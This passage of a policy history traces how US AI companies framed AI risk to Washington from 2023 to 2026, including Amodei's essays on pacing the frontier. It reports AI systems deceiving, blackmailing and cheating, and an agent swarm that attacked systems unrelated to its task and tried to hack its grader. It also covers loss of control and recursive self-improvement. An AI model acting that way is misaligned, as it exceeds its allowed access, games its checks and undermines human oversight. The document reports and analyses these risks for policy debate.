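Loss of control largely disappeared. Neither OpenAI nor Google raised the possibility that AI systems might act against their makers' wishes. Anthropic came closest. At the end of a list of measures against theft and espionage, it asked for a study of the security needed to keep "sufficient control" over highly agentic models, which can act on their own for long periods. A national security risk usually involves an enemy, such as a terrorist with a pathogen or a foreign intelligence service. A model that escapes its developer's control is hard to describe in those terms, so the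 new national security vocabulary suited catastrophes caused by enemies better than loss of control.

The proposed remedies also became weaker. In 2023 Amodei wanted compulsory tests before release and accepted that they might slow the industry down. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that developers should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them, and that the government first needed the means to gather that evidence. This was still a stronger request than OpenAI's or Google's, which kept testing voluntary.

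Near-term harms received less attention than weapons risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not mention bias, although each had promised the White House less than two years earlier that it would research the problem. Google raised privacy mainly to ask for a single national law with exemptions for publicly available data, which it needs to train models. It dealt with disinformation in a paragraph on watermarks near the end. Jobs received more attention than the other near-term harms, but mostly as a reason for training programmes. Of the three companies, only Anthropic asked the government to prepare for larger disruption, by adding questions about AI to census surveys and studying how AI might change the tax base.

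### How the companies compared with everyone else

The public's comments were very different. Carvão and colleagues at Harvard read 45 submissions closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify all 10,068. The model sorted each sender into Big Tech, Small Tech or civil society and assigned up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist, safety advocate or national security hawk. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 99% of sender types and 85% of worldviews. After discarding 485 comments as vague or off-topic, the researchers had 16 from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from civil society, which included private individuals, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo.

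Carvão and colleagues found that industry wanted innovation, competitiveness and preemption, while civil society wanted fairness, accountability and ways to seek redress. Companies "rarely mention algorithmic discrimination or equity". A group of 463 civil society comments contained little detailed policy but a lot of anger, much of it about lost jobs and AI companies using creative work without permission. Carvão and colleagues classed OpenAI and Meta as accelerationists and Microsoft as an advocate of responsible AI, and cited Google as an example of both. They called Anthropic a "notable exception" to the general absence of safety advocacy.

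The classification is of limited use for deciding whether concern about catastrophic risk was now being expressed as concern about national security. The researchers told the model to label a comment "national security hawk" if it stressed American leadership in a global race, but the label also covered export controls, defence and "emerging threats". A company worried about bioweapons could therefore get the same label as one that wanted to outsell China. The commenters also volunteered, so the totals reflect the views of people motivated to write, not Americans in general.

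### Why did the companies turn to competition?

The most obvious explanation is the new administration. If the companies were adapting to a new audience, they should all have changed their language at about the same time, regardless of what they sold, and they largely did. OpenAI and Google both quoted Vance approvingly, and Anthropic wrote of keeping America "dominant over China". Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, later described a shift in Washington over "the last seven or eight months" in Axios' *Inside the AI race*, an interview that Meta paid for. In about as direct a ranking as anyone at Meta has given, he said companies were alert to the risks and had written safety frameworks, but that "you can't lose the forest for the trees" and the country had to win the race.

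The companies had begun to talk this way before Trump took office. In March 2024, Meta (2024) defended open models to the Commerce Department partly by citing the United Nations' development goals and breakthroughs in health. By November, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) was promoting them as a way to put the United States ahead in a "global race for AI leadership". In early January 2025, Microsoft's Smith described a "golden opportunity for American AI" in a post. Fox Business' *Microsoft offers incoming Trump administration suggestions on AI policy* reported the post as advice to the incoming government.

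These dates are a bigger problem for the idea that R1 caused the change, since DeepSeek didn't release it until later that January. The companies also drew different conclusions from R1, which is not what one would expect if it had changed their minds. OpenAI cited it as a reason to protect fair use, Meta as a reason not to restrict open models, and Anthropic as a reason to test models before they spread. Google didn't mention DeepSeek at all. Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before it became well known. R1 probably made the argument about China more persuasive, but it doesn't seem to have changed what the companies asked for.

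The flood of state bills explains only part of what the companies asked for. Companies facing new state rules could be expected to ask Congress to override them and to look for an argument that worked in Washington, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did. Anthropic, however, took no position on preemption, even though laws on frontier models would have affected it as much as OpenAI. The state bills also don't explain why the companies wrote so much about energy, copyright and chips.

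Commercial interest is a much better predictor of how the companies differed. Meta gives its models away and opposed controls on exporting them. Google rents out computing power around the world and objected to an export rule that burdened cloud providers. OpenAI, which The New York Times was suing for copyright infringement, wanted fair use protected. Even Anthropic fits fairly well, because it sells access to closed models and would lose little from controls on chips or on rivals' open models, though compulsory testing would have burdened it somewhat. But commercial interest alone can't explain the timing, because OpenAI already had products to sell in 2023, when Altman asked for licences.

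The remaining possible explanation is the wording of the request. Officials asked how to preserve American dominance, and the companies answered that question. If this fully explains their replies, the same companies should have kept stressing catastrophic risk elsewhere, and there is some evidence that they did. Microsoft and Meta published their safety frameworks on weapons and cyberattacks in February 2025, within days of the request. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that includes all five companies, sent the White House a separate reply about managing "the most significant national security and public safety risks", with chemical and biological risks first. A company could leave these risks to the Forum and use its own reply to discuss energy and preemption.

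But the Forum and Anthropic were answering the same request, so its wording left room to put these risks first. The emphasis also continued after the request, as Altman was still arguing against mandatory approval of models when he testified in May. The new administration is the best explanation for when the companies' language changed as a group, while commercial interest best explains what each company then asked for.

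### The July 2025 plan and Anthropic's reply

The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Most of the companies got something they had asked for. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an AI policy database, officials promised a "supportive environment" for open models, as Meta had wanted. They also promised evaluations of Chinese models and faster federal adoption of AI.

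The administration stopped short of preempting state laws, a step Lehane had conceded in a footnote would need an act of Congress. Instead, agencies would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related money, but states would remain free to pass "prudent laws".

The administration addressed loss of control by proposing a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and on systems for controlling AI. The proposal went further than anything OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had requested on the subject in March. The stated reason was that the armed forces can't safely rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

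The plan treated near-term harms unevenly. The administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. But the plan did address harms to workers, with money for rapid retraining and a new federal hub to study AI's effect on jobs. The hub was in line with Anthropic's request for better economic data.

Anthropic replied the same day. It praised the plan's support for research on interpretability and control and for federal testing of models. By then, that testing was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China after all, and repeated its opposition to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

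Anthropic also wanted leading developers to meet "publicly-verifiable standards" for assessing and managing "catastrophic risks", ideally under a single national rule. It wrote that it "would have liked to see the report do more on this topic". In March it had not used the word "catastrophic" and had asked the government only to find ways to "encourage" companies to share more about how they test their models.

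## Why did company leaders return to catastrophic risk in 2026, and what do critics say?

OpenAI and Google left loss of control out of their March 2025 submissions to the White House. But on 12 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI backed a call from Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development, largely because of that danger. Anthropic had never stopped talking about catastrophic risk, so an explanation has to cover both why Amodei asked for so much more as 2026 went on and why his rivals came to agree with him.

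### January: a country of geniuses

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January and built it around a thought experiment. In about 2027 a "country" of 50 million people appears, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and the reader is national security adviser to a major state. The people stand for copies of an AI system. Amodei would worry about five things:

1. The country might have hostile goals of its own and the means to impose them.
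2. Terrorists might use it to cause destruction on a much larger scale.
3. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power.
4. Even a peaceful country might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
5. The flood of new technology might destabilise the world in ways that are hard to foresee.

In 2023 Amodei told senators that loss of control was too abstract to legislate against directly. By 2026 it was first on his list of risks, because researchers had seen AI systems deceive, blackmail and cheat. He still rejected the view that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, because he thought its proponents mistook "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He argued that the risk should be taken seriously even if nobody knows exactly how a disaster would happen, because training produces strange behaviour that nobody intended, some of it will be both persistent and destructive,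 and the possible damage grows with the model's abilities.

Bias, misinformation and privacy, which Amodei listed as short-term risks in 2023, are not among the five. The five include job loss, but only as mass unemployment.

He also complained that opportunity now drove political decisions about AI, even though real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his warnings about mass casualties, authoritarian states and AI companies themselves.

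Amodei's requests were modest by comparison. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wanted to start with transparency legislation requiring every frontier company to disclose its safety practices. He also asked for controls on chips and new laws on civil liberties. He thought stronger rules should wait for stronger evidence, because regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, still thought the essay's remedies were a better reason to read it than its warnings.

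### June: a power to block models

By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cyberattack skills he said had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He thought biological risks might soon follow, and loss of control perhaps not long after.

Amodei now thought transparency was not enough, and he modelled his proposal on aircraft regulation. An approved outside body would have to test every AI model above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. Officials could use this power only for those four risks, and there would be protections against political favouritism. This was essentially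 the compulsory testing he had asked the Senate for in 2023, with loss of control added.

Amodei devoted a section to jobs. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic had asked for little more than better data and a study of the tax base. Amodei now proposed wage insurance, which would make up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he thought a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support, perhaps paid for by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. Anthropic published a policy framework on job losses the same day and said it would back it with substantial funding.

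He also wanted to stop government agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance, but he did not mention bias, disinformation or harm to children. Although he took job loss seriously, the strongest measure, a regulator's power to block a model, again applied to catastrophic risk and not to job loss.

### Two reasons to slow down

The September essay added pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing.

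One reason was the speed of AI progress. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei feared that this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause what he estimated to be hundreds of billions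 of dollars in damage. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

His plan had three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuous access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition between them makes this legally difficult.
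3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. The essay lists "serious economic disruption" among the risks at its start, but none of the three steps deals with it.

Amodei thought the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 would have made little sense then. In his view, the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

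Public pressure probably affected the timing. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post. In his statement, reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". The post had 172 million views by the following week. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thought Amodei's essay was not necessarily a direct response. The resignation can't explain the whole change, because OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow work on Astra over cybersecurity concerns.

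### Who agreed, and to what

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though his business relationship with Anthropic, which rents a lot of data centre capacity from him, may have influenced him. Hassabis also gave his support.

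This was a considerable change for Altman, who had told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval for powerful models would be "disastrous". According to Huamani, OpenAI said days before Amodei's essay that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Such requirements need not include approval before release, so OpenAI's position may have changed less than it seems. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, was more explicit, asking for a national testing law "with the power to block" models that proved unsafe.

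Neither Meta nor Microsoft was among the four. Meta's position became a little clearer on 29 September, when President Trump met AI executives at the White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, talked about layers of auditing and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported. Both are compatible with developing AI as fast as before. But Meta's 2025 safety framework had left out loss of control, so the accord was a step for the company.

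Open Magazine listed Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and Nvidia at the meeting, but not Microsoft. Microsoft's absence is weak evidence of its views. Microsoft relies on OpenAI's models, so a slowdown at OpenAI would affect it anyway.

The accord gave the companies much less than some of them had just asked for. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up Trump's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Nobody could enforce the accord when it was signed, though the White House was considering giving it legal force.

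### The size of the lead over China

In the new position, competition still limits how far anyone may slow down. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued that democracies could slow only by the amount of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies were six months ahead, they could spend up to six months on safety before China caught up. Amodei argued that a Chinese lead would be dangerous because Chinese developers would run the alignment risks that American ones were trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

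This makes export controls part of safety policy. The fewer advanced chips China can buy, the longer the American lead, and the more time American companies can take. Amodei had made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023. In a May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic wrote that the main task was "to avoid squandering our advantage", above all in computing power. But the plan may not give Amodei the extra year or two he wanted, because his own limit allows it only if the lead is at least that long or China slows down as well.

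Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agreed that the United States could not simply stop alone, but objected that "lead" was never defined. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has more AI working in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. This matters a lot for Amodei's plan, because nobody can base the length of a slowdown on a lead they can't measure.

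Bauschard also argued that Amodei contradicted himself by fearing that AI would escape human control while assuming, in discussing China, that it would obey governments. The passage Bauschard quotes partly answers this objection, since Amodei's first worry about Chinese projects is that they might lose control. The objection works better against the argument for an American lead, because a bigger lead helps only if Americans still control the systems that provide it. Bauschard added that a growing American lead might tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan while it still could.

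Other critics opposed any slowdown. President Trump called the risk a hoax, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised Trump's instincts on the AI race. Yet Trump also signed the September accord, and his administration set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is hard to reconcile with calling the risk a hoax.

### Distraction or self-interest?

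Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. Critics had made a similar argument about the 2023 Senate hearings.

Amodei's June essay partly answers Shoker's objection. Besides the measures on jobs and surveillance, Amodei wanted to make fully autonomous weapons accountable to courts and legislatures and ban their use inside the United States. But he accepted them for defence against foreign adversaries, and wanted allied democracies to produce enough AI-powered drones. The essay therefore does little to address worries about what AI is doing in today's wars. Shoker's objection is stronger against the September plan, which has nothing on present harms.

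David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suspected regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to hold back its rivals. Berkowitz quoted the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accusing Amodei of wanting to "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic.

Anthropic replies that it has sought regulation for years, and its record supports this. It backed SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, then SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026, all of them transparency laws that apply to Anthropic itself. It also opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. But Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, because he feared that rules written too early would miss the most important risks.

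A long record makes opportunism less likely, but a company can support rules for years because they benefit it. The design of the rules is better evidence. A threshold based on computing power would apply first to Anthropic and its largest rivals and exempt most start-ups, which is the opposite of how regulatory capture usually works. Palihapitiya's point about open models is harder to dismiss. A government power to reverse releases would be a much greater burden on developers who give their models away, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

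OpenAI has been less consistent. In March 2025 it wanted companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership to be exempt from state rules on frontier model security. By September 2026, according to Huamani, it was promising to continue supporting state laws that strengthen "the broader AI safety ecosystem". Its better defence is that it paused training of its most advanced models, which costs money, unlike an endorsement on X. However, OpenAI itself chose when to pause and could choose when to resume.

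Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had been profitable for two quarters running and was beating OpenAI. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, and was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, with the current winner proposing the terms.

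Amodei's wording partly supports this criticism. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if every company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. But he also asked governments to require the outside evaluators and to support any limits on pace, so he was not proposing that companies keep all the power. The term "self-policing" describes much better the accord that the White House offered the companies two weeks later.

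### After the midterms

Some critics linked the September calls to the congressional elections in November. But the companies asked for more after the vote, when they should have lost interest if they had been speaking mainly for the campaign. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

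Anthropic's contribution was Amodei's 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Anthropic had already begun working with its evaluators. The speed limit was the most important addition because it would restrict how companies develop models as well as which ones they release.

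| Amodei's essay | Strongest request | Jobs | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Transparency law | One of five main risks | Controls on chips |
| June | Compulsory tests; power to block models | Wage insurance, tax incentives, income support | Tighter export controls; a coalition of democracies |
| September | Coordinated limits on the pace of progress | Among the risks, but not in the plan | No slowdown longer than the US lead |
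| November | A law with a speed limit on self-improvement | Not among the five principles | Cooperation on safety alongside export controls |

As the main requests grew stronger, they no longer covered jobs. Anthropic did not withdraw its June proposals on employment, but by November its chief executive was using his most prominent essays to ask for other measures.

Amodei still thought stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that with the right choices people could make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) was frustrated that Amodei asserted this optimism without arguing for it.

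Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the optimism was wrong. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown would run out of time and an international agreement was probably necessary. He wanted the United States to pause AI research before negotiating, both to gain time and to show Beijing that it was serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

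On 6 December, Amodei wrote that American companies should pause AI development only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but wrote that "we should try".
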